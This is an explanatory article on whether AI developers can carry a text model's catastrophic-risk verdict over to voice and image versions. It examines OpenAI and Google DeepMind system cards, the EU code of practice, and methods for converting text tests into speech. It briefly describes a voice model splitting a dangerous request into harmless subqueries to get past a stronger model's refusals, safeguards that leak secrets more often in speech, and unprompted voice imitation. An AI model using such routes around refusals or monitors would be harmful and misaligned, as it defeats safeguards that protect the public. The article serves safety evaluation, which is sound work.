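# Re-testing a text model's risk verdict in speech and images

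## What it means for a new modality to inherit a risk verdict

Companies that build advanced AI models test them before release for abilities that could help cause a catastrophe, such as guiding someone through making a biological weapon or breaking into computer systems. In most of these tests, a tester types a question or task and the model replies in text. Many models can now also process and produce speech and images. Each of these forms of input or output is called a *modality*. When a company adds a modality to a model it has already assessed, it can test the model again in that modality or carry over the earlier finding.

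GPT-4o is an early case. It is a single neural network that takes in text, audio, images and video, and produces text, audio and images. OpenAI first released it with text output only and added voice later. The main record is OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card*, published in August 2024, which describes the model, its safety tests and the protections OpenAI added. In a footnote, OpenAI wrote that most of its evaluations for catastrophic risk covered text and vision. Later in the card, it described the same results as covering text, with persuasion also tested in audio. Its accounts of the individual tests don't mention images.

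| Risk category | What OpenAI tested | Modality | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 172 hacking challenges, from high-school to professional level | Text | Low |
| Biological threats | How well experts and novices answered questions about creating a threat, with and without the model; automated question sets | Text | Low |
| Model autonomy | Multi-step computer tasks, coding, machine-learning research | Text | Low |
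| Persuasion | Shifts in people's political opinions | Text and audio | Medium in text, low in audio |

OpenAI's rules at the time set a model's overall risk score to its highest category score, so GPT‑4o was rated medium. In the summary at the top of the web edition of its *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024), OpenAI concluded that the model's voice "doesn't meaningfully increase Preparedness risks". Preparedness is the company's name for its work on catastrophic risk.

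OpenAI measured the persuasiveness of GPT-4o's voice directly, but for hacking, biology and autonomy it inferred the voice model's risk from text results. The inference may well have been right. Given ten attempts at each hacking challenge, GPT-4o solved 19% of the high-school ones, none of the collegiate ones and 1% of the professional ones, and it completed none of the autonomy tasks in 100 trials. A voice seems unlikely to close gaps of that size. OpenAI also had more than 100 outside testers probe the model over about four months, and it ran spoken versions of its text safety tests. But those checks dealt mostly with refusals and unwanted content, and much less with dangerous skill. OpenAI tested medical knowledge only in text, and said someone still had to find out whether audio results would match text results on such tests, as they had for refusals.

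### The parts of a verdict

The definitions here come from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rules for models that could contribute to severe harm. It replaced the version OpenAI had applied to GPT-4o, dropping the ratings "low" and "medium" and moving persuasion out of the framework. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting the 2025 version.

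A *capability evaluation* measures what a model can do, rather than what it will usually agree to do. OpenAI therefore aims to test a version that hardly ever refuses, at the highest settings and with the best supporting software available. Drawing out a model's full ability in this way is called *elicitation*. For the GPT-4o biology tests, OpenAI trained a research-only version that answered risky questions directly.

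A *capability threshold* is the level of dangerous ability at which a developer's framework requires stronger protection. OpenAI calls its first such level High. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches High if it gives a novice, someone with only a basic technical background, meaningful help that enables them to create a known threat. The model's *uplift* is the difference between what that person can do with the model and what they could do with unlimited access to the tools of 2021. The level above High is Critical, which requires protections even during development.

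*Safeguards* are measures that keep people from misusing a capable model, such as trained refusals, monitors that block content, and account bans. The *risk verdict* is the developer's formal finding on whether a model reaches a threshold and whether the remaining risk is acceptable. At OpenAI, an internal committee called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, and the company's leadership decides.

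### Hearing, speaking, drawing, delegating

"Adding a modality" can mean several different changes. A model that accepts speech receives the same words as in a typed question, plus information a transcript lacks, such as tone, accent, background noise and interruptions. If it still answers in text, any filter on its answers can stay the same.

Adding speech output is a bigger change, because the sound can do harm whatever the words are, and a typed question-and-answer test would not detect that harm. OpenAI found rare cases in which GPT-4o imitated the user's voice without being asked. It also discussed how people could deliberately misuse the same ability to impersonate others for fraud.

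An image model can put labels, layout and dense text into one picture. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) covers a model with a "thinking" mode that also searches the web and reasons before it produces the image, so the picture can contain the results of research the user didn't do.

The hardest case to classify is a voice model that hands difficult work to another model. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) covers GPT-Live-1 and a smaller sibling, which can listen and speak at the same time and pass complex requests to OpenAI's other models. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* index also lists cards for newer voice and image versions, GPT-Live-1.1 and ChatGPT Images 2.6. Because GPT-Live delegates, a caller may hear it speak an answer that a far stronger model worked out. OpenAI opened GPT-Live-1 to outside developers in September 2026. Its *Build more natural voice experiences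 with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* describes the model as delegating to the models and tools "it is paired with", so the same voice could be connected to a weak system or a strong one.

A new release's *parent model* is the already assessed model from which it takes its risk verdict. For GPT-4o with a voice, the parent is GPT-4o in text. The idea is more complicated when a voice model delegates work to other models, because the parent is then whichever model does the work, and there may be several.

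### Too weak, or capable but safeguarded

A model can pass a risk assessment because it is too weak to be dangerous, or because safeguards reduce the risk from its dangerous capabilities. OpenAI reports on these separately. Its Capabilities Report covers whether the model has crossed a threshold, and its Safeguards Report covers whether the protections are sufficient. With a new modality, a model that passed for the first reason may no longer be too weak to be dangerous, and one that passed for the second may no longer have sufficient safeguards.

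If the parent model passed because it was too weak to be dangerous, the developer needs to re-test capability in the new modality. GPT-4o's low ratings reflected limited capability, since OpenAI assigned them before taking any safeguards into account. If the spoken version had refused less often than the typed one, that would have been a defect, but the finding that the model could not do the dangerous task would still have held. Only a gain in ability large enough to cross the threshold could overturn such a verdict.

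If the parent model passed because of its safeguards, the developer has already conceded the capability, so measuring it again settles little. For example, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI designated Astra its first model to meet the Critical threshold in cybersecurity, which means that with the right tools it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. If OpenAI added speech to Astra, reading the hacking tests aloud to it would tell the company little. The company would want to know whether refusals and monitors still catch a dangerous request when it arrives as sound. It would need to re-test capability only for a safeguarded model below Critical that the new modality might raise to the next level.

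The GPT-Live card contains both kinds of verdict. The Safety Advisory Group found the voice models too weak, when working without delegation, for either to plausibly be High in any category. For delegated work, OpenAI relied on the safeguards of the underlying models, and in biology it added monitors that can interrupt or end a call. In cybersecurity, it also noted that the voice models could not execute code and lacked broad access to tools of their own, and it promised to reassess before enabling more. It skipped the self-improvement evaluations because both voice models scored below GPT-5.5 Thinking on several tests of general ability. The card gives no biology or cybersecurity scores for the voice models, so readers must largely trust the group's judgment that they are weak.

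A developer can also choose stricter safeguards without proof that they are required. After an expert reviewed some of ChatGPT Images 2.0's pictures, OpenAI safeguarded the model as though it were High in biology. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* reports that the successor tested below High and that OpenAI kept the biology safeguards. The verdict therefore depends less on the capability tests being accurate and more on the safeguards working on images.

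### The inheritance argument

The *inheritance argument* is the reasoning a developer uses to apply a parent model's risk verdict to a new modality. Developers reason similarly when the modality stays the same. In the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI (2026) took that model's safety results as a good guide to how GPT-5.5 Pro would do, since Pro is a setting that gives the same model extra parallel computation. OpenAI tested Pro separately where it judged that this setting could change the risk or the safeguards needed. A new modality adds a difficulty because the old tests may not fit it.

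Developers seldom write the argument out. In full it has four premises:

1. The parent's verdict was sound, with room to spare.
2. The new modality does not raise what the model can do, or what it can help someone do.
3. The new modality opens no route to harm that the text tests left out.
4. The safeguards work as well in the new modality as they did before.

If all four hold, the verdict carries over.

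The phrase "with room to spare" matters because no test draws out everything a model can do. OpenAI treats the result of any one-time attempt as a lower bound on what people may later get from the model. A parent model that scored just under a threshold is therefore a poor one to inherit from, since a small gain in speech or images would push the new modality over it. GPT-4o's hacking results were well below the threshold, but its text persuasion result had only just reached medium, so it was much less certain which side of the line the model was on.

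There is decent reason to believe that a new modality adds no ability. Where one network handles every modality, as in GPT-4o, what the model learned from text is at least potentially available in speech, and it is not obvious why speech would add to its knowledge of chemistry. The premise that a new modality gives people no extra help is weaker, because uplift depends on the person as well as the model. Somebody who could not follow a written protocol might manage with a patient voice answering questions while their hands are busy, even if the model's knowledge is unchanged. A test that grades only the model's answers would miss this added help.

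The premise about new routes to harm can fail when nobody tests for those routes, as ChatGPT Images 2.0 illustrates. OpenAI prompted the model for pictures, such as infographics, that might help a novice make dangerous substances like biotoxins, and a bioweapons expert judged the results. In a limited number of cases, the expert found the pictures accurate enough that they might give a novice uplift. Re-running a written quiz would have missed this because it would have produced no pictures to judge. For cybersecurity and self-improvement, OpenAI relied on an argument rather than a test. It reasoned that an image model cannot create and run code, and so saw no evidence of meaningful risk. That argument is reasonable for a model that only produces images, but it weakens as developers add tools and reasoning.

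Many safeguards were built to read text. GPT-4o's content filter worked on a transcript of the conversation, so it could not catch anything the transcription lost. OpenAI also reported anecdotal signs that the model's safe behaviour weakened with poor audio, background noise, echoes and interruptions. These problems do not affect the catastrophic-risk verdict if the parent model passed because it was too weak, but they are most of what the developer has to check if it passed because of its safeguards. In that second case, new routes to harm are also a safeguard problem, because a monitor that learned to spot dangerous paragraphs may not recognise a dangerous diagram.

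### Compared with what?

Text usually stays available after a voice or image feature is added, so someone misusing the model can choose whichever modality works better for each step. The release therefore adds only the risk that the new modality creates beyond text. A lower overall score in speech doesn't settle whether the release adds risk, because speech could still work better than text for some steps.

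For each dangerous task *i*, let *t*ᵢ be the chance that a person succeeds with the model's help in text, and *s*ᵢ the same chance in speech. A person who has both and knows which is better for the task succeeds with a chance of at least max(*t*ᵢ, *s*ᵢ). The new modality therefore adds at least max(0, *s*ᵢ − *t*ᵢ) to the chance of success on that task. This amount is never negative, however badly speech does on other tasks.

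In a hypothetical test of 100 tasks, people succeed at 40 using text and 30 using speech, with 25 tasks in both groups. Speech scores ten points lower, but someone with access to both can do 45 tasks, five more than with text alone. If those five matter, comparing only the average scores would miss the most important result. The total could be higher than 45 because people can also combine modalities within a task, for example by getting a method in text and a diagram of the apparatus as an image.

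A less capable modality can still be riskier if its safeguards are weaker. Suppose that without safeguards, a model gives working help on 60% of dangerous requests in text and 40% in speech. If safeguards stop 99% of that help in text but only 80% in speech, the model still gives working help on 0.6% of dangerous requests in text and 8% in speech, a rate about thirteen times as high.

A low score in speech counts for more when the developer sells voice access without typed access to the same ability. The developer still has to show that the score reflects the model and not a flaw in the test, such as a synthetic voice that garbled the question.

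Comparing a new modality with text measures what one release adds, but the High threshold in biology compares a person who has the model with a person who has the tools of 2021. A developer could add speech, then images, then video, find each time that the increase over the previous release was too small to matter, and still cross the threshold.

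## Carrying a verdict over without re-testing

A developer that adds speech or images to an assessed model doesn't always have to repeat its dangerous-capability tests. OpenAI's framework doesn't require testing for some of these releases. In the European Union, a code of practice lets developers do less for a model that closely resembles one they have already assessed.

### OpenAI's scope rule

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a new or updated release needs an assessment if it could plausibly reach a capability threshold and no existing Safeguards Report addresses the risks at that level. The company then runs *scalable evaluations*, automated tests that measure a proxy for the dangerous ability. The results go into a Capabilities Report, and the Safety Advisory Group decides whether the model has crossed the threshold, has not crossed it, or needs further study, for example by outside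 experts or in a laboratory.

OpenAI's examples of what the rule covers include every frontier model it plans to release. They also include significant changes to an existing model, such as publishing its weights (the numbers that make up the trained network) or adding major features, but only if the change means the old reports no longer reasonably apply. The examples don't mention new modalities. A voice could count as a major feature, but someone still has to judge whether a report about typed conversations applies to spoken ones. The Safety Advisory Group settles unclear cases.

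A footnote covers models that OpenAI makes by distilling, fine-tuning or quantising one it has already found to be below High. These ordinarily need no additional safety measures, unless there is reason to believe their capability has risen significantly. Distilling means training a model, usually a smaller one, to imitate another. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, and quantising means storing its numbers less precisely so that it takes less computing power to run. Distilling and quantising usually reduce a model's ability, so the presumption is sensible for them. It is less safe when fine-tuning teaches a model to speak or draw, because that adds a skill the original model lacked.

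The footnote doesn't apply when the parent is at High or above, but the parent's Safeguards Report may still cover the new release. OpenAI expects most releases to need few safeguards and little stress-testing beyond what earlier releases already had.

OpenAI assesses a release when it has reason to think the release might be dangerous, which is somewhat circular because an assessment is the usual way to find out. The policy can still work, since a company knows a good deal about a model before testing it for dangerous capabilities, including its size, how it was trained, and how it does on ordinary benchmarks. But if those benchmarks are in text, they are a poor guide to what is new about a model that talks.

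AI Lab Watch's newsletter review, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, judges the 2025 edition clearly better than its predecessor but underspecified, and objects that the sections on safeguards set no level of assurance. The word "plausible" in the scope rule is open to the same objection, because two committees could both follow the rule yet disagree about whether a one-in-a-hundred chance is plausible.

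OpenAI intends to revise the framework. On 18 August, it announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it needed an approach that goes beyond the current one. The changes it described concern monitoring, alignment and security, especially during training, not which releases need testing. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that models are now approaching or reaching thresholds that OpenAI mostly wrote in 2023. When OpenAI rated Astra as Critical on 1 September, it still linked to the April 2025 edition of the framework.

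OpenAI has a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets California's frontier AI law and the European code. OpenAI (2026) published it in May and described the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

The governance framework covers more than the Preparedness Framework in two ways that matter for voice. It counts an incident as severe at about 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses, while the Preparedness Framework's threshold is thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in losses. It also covers harmful manipulation, which is closely related to the persuasion category that OpenAI dropped from the Preparedness Framework in 2025. Persuasion was the only catastrophic-risk category in which OpenAI had tested GPT-4o's voice directly. OpenAI now calls its approach to manipulation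 exploratory and believes that monitoring after release may address the risk better than testing beforehand. A voice model could therefore satisfy both frameworks even if no one has measured how persuasive its voice is.

### The European test for a close relative

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets out how developers who sign it can meet their duties under the EU AI Act. Its safety chapter lists the ability to process several modalities as a potential source of *systemic risk*, the Act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models. Developers must consider that list when they look for risks, but a new modality doesn't automatically trigger a full round of tests.

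Appendix 2 of the chapter reduces the work for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a *safe reference model*. The reference model must either have been on the market before the Code appeared, or have completed the full risk assessment with an acceptable result and had its report received by the EU's AI Office. The developer must also know the reference model well and have no other good reason to doubt that its risks are acceptable. The Code assumes that a company knows its own models well.

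The developer then compares the two models separately for each systemic risk. The new one qualifies if:

- after looking for risks, the developer foresees no materially different way for the harm to come about;
- the new model scores no higher than the reference on relevant lightweight benchmarks, within a negligible margin of error;
- the developer knows of no difference in design, abilities, tendencies, tools or safeguards that is likely to raise the risk materially.

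The developer may ignore small gains in ability that don't materially increase the risk, but it must leave a safety margin large enough to cover measurement error and gaps in its knowledge of the reference model.

These conditions come close to the four premises of the inheritance argument. They are stricter than OpenAI's scope rule in one important way, because they require someone to run benchmarks on the new model. The weak point is the choice of benchmarks. A developer could give an image model a written quiz, find that it scores below its text relative, and learn nothing about its diagrams. Only the search for new risk scenarios would catch this, and only if someone thought of diagrams. The condition about known differences has a similar flaw. A company that has never tested its filters on speech knows of no weakness in them, though it could hardly call such a weakness unforeseeable.

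A model that qualifies does not need an independent outside evaluation, and its developer does not have to publish a summary of its report. Outsiders may therefore see the least evidence in the cases that depend most on the developer's own reasoning.

### Why developers reuse verdicts

There is a good case for carrying a verdict over without re-testing. OpenAI gave faster releases as a reason for relying on automated tests, with occasional deeper studies to check that those tests still track the danger. The deeper studies are slow. The European code suggests at least 20 working days for most kinds of evaluation. A team that spent 20 working days on each of the text, speech, image and small versions of one model, one after another, would need 80 working days, or about four months, and a successor might be out by then.

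Experts who can judge whether a protocol for growing a pathogen would work are also scarce. If they spend a month testing a voice model plainly weaker than the company's flagship, they have a month less for the flagship. Since an attacker would presumably prefer the strongest model available, testing that one thoroughly and reasoning about the rest may find more danger per hour of expert time than testing every model lightly.

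How well a verdict carries over without re-testing depends on the reasoning for carrying it over. Google DeepMind released the image model Gemini 3.1 Flash Image in February 2026, and OpenAI released ChatGPT Images 2.0 in April and GPT-Live in July. Google DeepMind's model card, *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (2026), includes a short frontier-safety assessment. The company calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. The table lists the grounds the two developers relied on.

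| Release and risk | Ground for the verdict | Evidence in the card |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Image, all categories | Likely to perform like Gemini 3.1 Pro, which reached no threshold | A statement that assessments showed this; no scores |
| ChatGPT Images 2.0, cybersecurity and self-improvement | Image models can't create and run code in a way that would enable these harms | The argument itself; no test |
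| GPT-Live without delegation, all categories | Could not plausibly be High | The Safety Advisory Group's judgment; no scores |
| GPT-Live, delegated work | The underlying models' safeguards apply | A description of the safeguards; no biology or hacking results |
| GPT-Live, cybersecurity | No code execution and no broad access to tools of its own | A description of the product at launch |
| GPT-Live, self-improvement | Less capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking | A reference to several tests of general ability; no names or scores |

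### A stronger relative as an upper bound

The comparisons with Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 Thinking rely on the reasoning that if a stronger model can't do the dangerous task, a weaker one can't either. This would be conclusive if developers knew exactly what the stronger model could do. In practice they have a test score, which OpenAI itself treats as only a lower bound on that model's ability, so the score doesn't show that either model is unable to do the task.

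Let *p* be the parent's measured score on some dangerous task, and let *e* be the extra ability that better elicitation would have revealed. Let *d* be the amount by which the new model is weaker than the parent on that same task when both perform at their best. The new model's true ability is then *p* + *e* − *d*. If *T* is the score that marks the threshold, the verdict carries over only when

*p* + *e* − *d* < *T*.

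Suppose the threshold is 60, the parent scored 50, and better elicitation would have added 15 points. The parent was wrongly judged safe, because its true ability was 65. A new model 10 points weaker would still be safe, at 55, but a new model of equal ability would not. The verdict can therefore hold for a much weaker new model even if the parent was imperfectly tested.

Google DeepMind argued that Gemini 3.1 Flash Image would probably perform similarly to Gemini 3.1 Pro, which puts the gap *d* near zero. Any safety margin for the verdict must then come from Pro's own results, but the image model's card doesn't give Pro's distance from any threshold.

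The choice of Pro is also unusual because Google DeepMind built the image model on a different one, Gemini 3 Flash, and the card refers readers to that model's documentation for architecture and training data. Using the verdict on the family's most capable model is more cautious than using the one on Flash, if the aim is to set an upper limit. But shared construction is then weaker evidence that the two models are alike, so the evidence has to come from testing. The card's published comparisons cover matters like visual quality and editing, and they include only other image generators, such as Gemini 3 Pro Image and GPT-Image 1.5, not Gemini 3.1 Pro.

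One of those comparisons is relevant to dangerous uses, though Google DeepMind ran it to assess ordinary quality. For the factual accuracy of its infographics, the model received an Elo rating of 1,114 ± 14 with thinking and search switched on, and 1,074 ± 12 without them. A 40-point lead means winning about 56% of direct comparisons, so thinking and search made the diagrams modestly more accurate. The bioweapons expert who reviewed pictures from ChatGPT Images 2.0 was also concerned with accuracy. A test of Gemini 3.1 Pro's written answers could not have measured the accuracy of its images.

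None of this is evidence that Gemini 3.1 Flash Image is dangerous. Google DeepMind reports that it renders small text and long paragraphs poorly and has limited world knowledge and factual accuracy, which would make it a poor source of laboratory instructions. The premise that the new modality adds no ability may well be true. But the card contains no argument for the separate premise that pictures create no new way to cause harm, and a similar overall level of ability doesn't establish it.

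The bound is much better suited to self-improvement, the category in which OpenAI compared GPT-Live with GPT-5.5 Thinking. To reach OpenAI's High threshold there, a model must help the company's researchers as much as giving each of them a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant would. That takes broad competence at reasoning and code, which tests of general ability measure fairly directly and which speech adds little to. OpenAI would have made the argument easier to check by naming the tests and giving the scores, but it is hard to see how a weaker voice model would do better than GPT-5.5 Thinking in this category.

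A text model's risk is a poor upper limit on the risk of a voice or image model when the harm depends on the form of the output. A text model may give far more information than a voice model about how fraud works and still be unable to imitate a relative's voice on the telephone. It may produce a better protocol than an image model and still leave a novice unsure how to connect the apparatus, which one labelled drawing could show. In these cases *d* is negative for that task, whatever the overall scores. Speech can also carry less risk than text. OpenAI rated GPT-4o's voice as less persuasive than its text, so the sign of *d* has to be determined for each kind of harm.

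Even if we knew for certain that one model was no more capable than another, we still wouldn't know whether its safeguards worked. If the stronger model is dangerous and the developer released it because its filters work, the weaker model could also be dangerous but lack effective filters.

### Arguments from a missing ability

For cybersecurity and self-improvement, OpenAI didn't compare ChatGPT Images 2.0 with another model. It relied on the argument that image models can't run code.

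OpenAI's own definitions support this. The High threshold in cybersecurity covers models that remove bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for instance by automating whole operations or the discovery and use of security flaws. A model that outputs only images can't do that. The model here could draw working code, since it handles dense text, but someone would have to copy the code out and run it, and a text model would be quicker. Realistic images, such as a forged identity card, might help with the deception that often begins an intrusion, which is a real harm but far from an automated attack.

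The argument that "image models can't run code" describes only the part of ChatGPT Images 2.0 that draws, but users have access to the whole product, including the search and reasoning of its thinking mode. As OpenAI adds tools behind the drawing stage, the argument describes less of the product. OpenAI later tested an image model on cybersecurity directly.

The wording of the conclusion is also weak. OpenAI wrote that it had no evidence of meaningful risk in these categories, but one would expect that before a test whether or not the risk existed. OpenAI's governance framework, published five weeks later, describes a stricter practice. OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule that out, even without direct evidence. By that standard, OpenAI needed a positive reason to believe the image model was below High. The inability to run code is such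 a reason, so the verdict probably still holds, but because of the product's design rather than the absence of evidence.

OpenAI did examine generated images for biological risk, and the expert's findings led it to add safeguards. It would have been wrong to rely on the argument that an image generator could add little to biological risk, however plausible that seemed before testing. This is only one case, too few to estimate how often untested premises fail.

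OpenAI was more careful with its similar argument for GPT-Live. It described the cybersecurity risk as highly constrained *at launch* and promised to reassess before adding tools. The governance framework calls for this sort of statement. When OpenAI accepts a risk, it records the foreseeable conditions under which its justification may no longer hold. OpenAI has since let outside developers connect GPT-Live-1 to other models and tools, so whether the justification still holds depends partly on what they connect.

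### When another model does the work

GPT-Live's risk verdict has two parts, one for the voice model alone and one for the work it delegates to another model. Each part is reasonable, but the product's safety also depends on what passes between the two models.

Suppose a caller asks for help with something dangerous. If the voice model forwards the request as spoken, the stronger model receives the same request it would in a typed conversation and can refuse in the same way. But suppose the voice model splits the request into several background questions, each harmless by itself, and then assembles the answers. The stronger model would have little reason to refuse, and the voice model wouldn't need any dangerous knowledge of its own. OpenAI doesn't report that this happens or describe in the card how GPT-Live phrases the requests it hands over.

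OpenAI's monitors on the call itself are the natural defence because they can follow the whole conversation, and OpenAI can also act against the caller's account. For catastrophic risk, these monitors may matter more than the safeguards inherited from the other models. OpenAI gives no figures for how often the monitors catch a dangerous biology conversation.

The published tests and the published verdict also cover different setups. OpenAI ran the card's evaluations, which deal with unwanted content such as sexual material and self-harm, on GPT-Live with delegation, because that is how people use it. The Safety Advisory Group's finding that the models could not plausibly be High concerns them without delegation. The published scores therefore can't be used even as a rough indication of the voice model's own ability, because another model may have helped produce the answers.

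Under the European code, delegation would itself be a difference to examine, because the code lists a model's access to tools as a risk source and counts other AI models as tools. Comparing the voice model alone with a safe reference model would leave out the access that makes GPT-Live useful.

### No firmer than its source

Every argument of this kind starts from the verdict on the parent model, and developers tend to state that verdict with more confidence than outsiders have in it. Anthropic's risk report, for example, concluded that as of July 2026 the risk of its models causing catastrophic harm through *misalignment*, meaning that they pursue aims their developers didn't intend, was low. METR, which evaluates AI models, examined this claim in its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026).

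METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

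Uncertainty accumulates across the premises. Suppose an assessor is 80% sure the parent's verdict is sound and 95% sure of each of the other three premises. If the four are independent, the chance that all of them hold is 0.8 × 0.95³, or about 69%. The remaining 31% is the chance that the argument gives no good reason for the verdict, not the chance that the new model is dangerous, since the model might still be safe if a premise fails. Even if the assessor were certain of the other three premises, the chance that all four hold would be only 80%.

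Carrying a verdict over is riskier in long chains. A voice model could inherit its verdict from a text model that had itself inherited one from an earlier model, with a small increase in risk at each step. The European Code largely prevents this by requiring that a safe reference model either completed the full assessment itself or was on the market before the Code appeared. OpenAI's footnote on derived models requires only an earlier determination that the parent was below High. The Safety Advisory Group's judgment on GPT-Live would seem to count as one, although OpenAI published no capability scores for GPT-Live.

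If a reference model later loses its status, the developer has six months under the Code to find another suitable reference or complete the parts of the assessment it had skipped. Appendix 2 doesn't require the developer to withdraw the newer model in the meantime.

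## Converting text evaluations into speech

A developer that wants to test a voice model rather than rely on the text verdict can start with its existing large sets of written questions, which have answer keys and automatic graders. Software can read the questions aloud. The result is a *converted evaluation*, a text test with its questions or answers turned into speech or images.

### Reading the test aloud

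The tester picks text items that make sense when spoken and converts each one to audio with a text-to-speech system. The tester then plays the audio to the model, transcribes the spoken reply, and gives the transcript to the grader that marked the original text answers. Because the items and the grader stay the same, the tester can compare the text and speech scores directly.

In 2024, OpenAI used Voice Engine, its own synthetic-voice system, to convert its existing text tests for unwanted content into speech for GPT-4o. It then ran its usual text classifier on transcripts of the spoken answers. GPT-4o avoided unsafe answers 95% of the time in text and 93% in audio, and it avoided needless refusals 81% of the time in text and 82% in audio. OpenAI described this as strong transfer, which seems fair, though unsafe answers rose from 5% in text to 7% in audio, and the scores alone don't show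 whether that rise is more than chance.

OpenAI also checked whether the user's voice affected the results. It kept the assistant's voice fixed and generated the user's side in three of its official voices and in 27 voices sampled from English speakers from many countries. The questions came from four public tests of knowledge and common sense, including exam questions on virology, college biology and computer security. Scores were slightly but not significantly lower with the 27 voices, and refusals didn't vary.

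OpenAI put virology questions to GPT-4o in 27 voices, but the results don't show whether the model answers them as well in speech as in text. The experiment compared the voices only with each other, not with text, and OpenAI warned against comparing the scores with published ones because it had used a random subset of the questions.

OpenAI acknowledged several limits of the method. Equations, code and anything that depends on layout sound awkward or lose information when a machine reads them aloud, so OpenAI skipped or rewrote them. The model might also answer wrongly because the synthetic voice garbled the question. Synthetic clips lack much of what is found in real calls, such as varied intonation, background noise and other people talking. A transcript of the model's answer leaves out sound effects and sudden changes of voice, so OpenAI used a separate audio classifier to detect voice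 cloning.

An audio grader would catch problems that transcripts miss, but it has its own bias. In *LALM-as-a-Judge*, Ivry and Watanabe (2026) re-synthesised 100 harmless spoken dialogues one turn at a time without changing the words. Models rating the dialogues' safety from 0 to 1 then gave scores 0.014 to 0.031 higher, even though a speech recogniser recognised the words almost exactly as well as before. OpenAI's text classifier couldn't have had this bias, but in an audio grader it could produce a difference as large as the one OpenAI found between text and speech.

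*VoxSafeBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests voice models on 22 safety, fairness and privacy tasks in English and Chinese, mostly using synthetic speech. For some of the tasks, three adults recorded the same scripts. Switching from synthetic to human speech changed average scores on the safety and privacy tasks by at most 3.2 percentage points, and neither kind of voice consistently produced better scores.

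OpenAI still converts text to speech, but for GPT-Live it changed the comparison, testing the new voice models against the older ones they replaced. It wrote difficult prompts based on its safety policies and turned them into speech. On prompts about illicit behaviour, GPT-Live-1 scored 0.97 and its predecessor 0.63. This is good evidence of improvement, but OpenAI's table has no scores for text prompts, so it can't show whether a finding from text carries over to speech. OpenAI also cautioned that results on constructed prompts may not hold in real use, and it ran a separate test on real users' speech.

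### Refusing and knowing

GPT-4o's scores of 95% and 93% measure what the model will or won't say. As OpenAI acknowledged, these scores don't establish that GPT-4o's text results on medical tests, such as 89% on questions from the US medical licensing exam, would hold in speech. The same caution should apply to catastrophic-risk evaluations, because a question about troubleshooting a virus culture is much more like a medical exam question than a refusal test.

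A model usually needs only the gist of a request to refuse it. It could miss half the words in a question about nerve agents and still recognise that it should decline, but to answer usefully it would need the exact compound, the quantities and a correct chain of reasoning. Converting the question into speech could therefore reduce either the model's ability or its refusals without reducing the other.

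Safety tests and capability tests also need different versions of the model. If a tester reads biology questions to the public version and the score drops, the model may be less capable in speech, or it may just refuse more often. Only a version that hardly ever refuses can show which. Mishearing also makes the scores harder to interpret, because an irrelevant answer to a dangerous question counts as a success on a safety test and a failure on a capability test.

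Some kinds of safe behaviour transfer from text to speech better than others. Wang and colleagues gave models the same items as text, as clean speech, and as speech with varied voices and background sounds. The models still refused plainly harmful requests in speech. Gemini-3-Pro, for instance, refused 82.5% of them in English text and 92.1% in clean speech. But when the researchers asked it to repeat, format or save material containing a secret such as an account number or access key, it leaked the secret in 23.9% of cases in text, 77.7% in clean speech and 81.2% in varied speech.

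A developer that had tested only refusals would have concluded that Gemini-3-Pro's safeguards carried over to speech. The leaks don't seem to come from a failure to recognise secrets, because the related Gemini-3-Flash identified 98% of them as sensitive in clean English audio, then leaked 88.8% when asked to handle them. The open models did not get worse in this way. Qwen3-Omni had little protection even in text, leaking 72.6% of secrets there and 69.5% in clean speech.

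### Four versions of every question

A lower score in speech can have several causes. The synthetic voice may have garbled the question, the model may reason less well from sound than from text or answer less well aloud, or the transcriber may have garbled the reply. Only the model's own failings say anything about its ability. To separate them, a tester can run every item on the same model in four ways:

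1. the original text in, text out;
2. a machine transcript of the synthetic clip in, text out;
3. the clip itself in, text out;
4. the clip in, speech out.

The scores below are invented, for a test of 100 questions.

| Condition | Correct answers | Change from the row above | Likely source of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | 50 | | |
| Transcript of the clip | 44 | −6 | Words lost in synthesis or transcription |
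| Speech in, text out | 42 | −2 | Listening instead of reading |
| Speech in, speech out | 33 | −9 | Speaking instead of writing, plus errors in transcribing the answer |

The 17-point drop between the first and last scores, about a third of the first, overstates how much speech reduces the model's ability. Six of those points were lost before the model took part in the test, and a real caller might recover them by repeating a word. The nine points lost in the last step also need checking. If a person listens to the wrong answers and finds that the transcriber spoiled four of them, speaking accounts for only five of the nine points.

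The transcript condition is an imperfect control because the speech recogniser may mistranscribe a term that the model would recognise in the audio. The third score can then be higher than the second, which is a reason to keep the original text as a reference. *Robustness of Text-Only Adapted Speech LLMs for Spoken Semantic Parsing* (2026) uses such a design to test how well models turn spoken requests into structured commands. It compares models that receive speech directly with a pipeline that transcribes first, and also gives the models correct transcripts to show what they could do without transcription errors.

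The comparison works only if the same language model handles both speech and text. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (Billa, 2026) compared three open speech models with the language models inside them, which were given transcripts from Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser. On clean audio, one of the speech models, Ultravox, behaved almost exactly like its language model working from transcripts. When both were wrong on a news-classification task, they chose the same wrong label 96% of the time. The transcript was correct in 81% of these shared errors, so those mistakes came from the language model rather than the audio.

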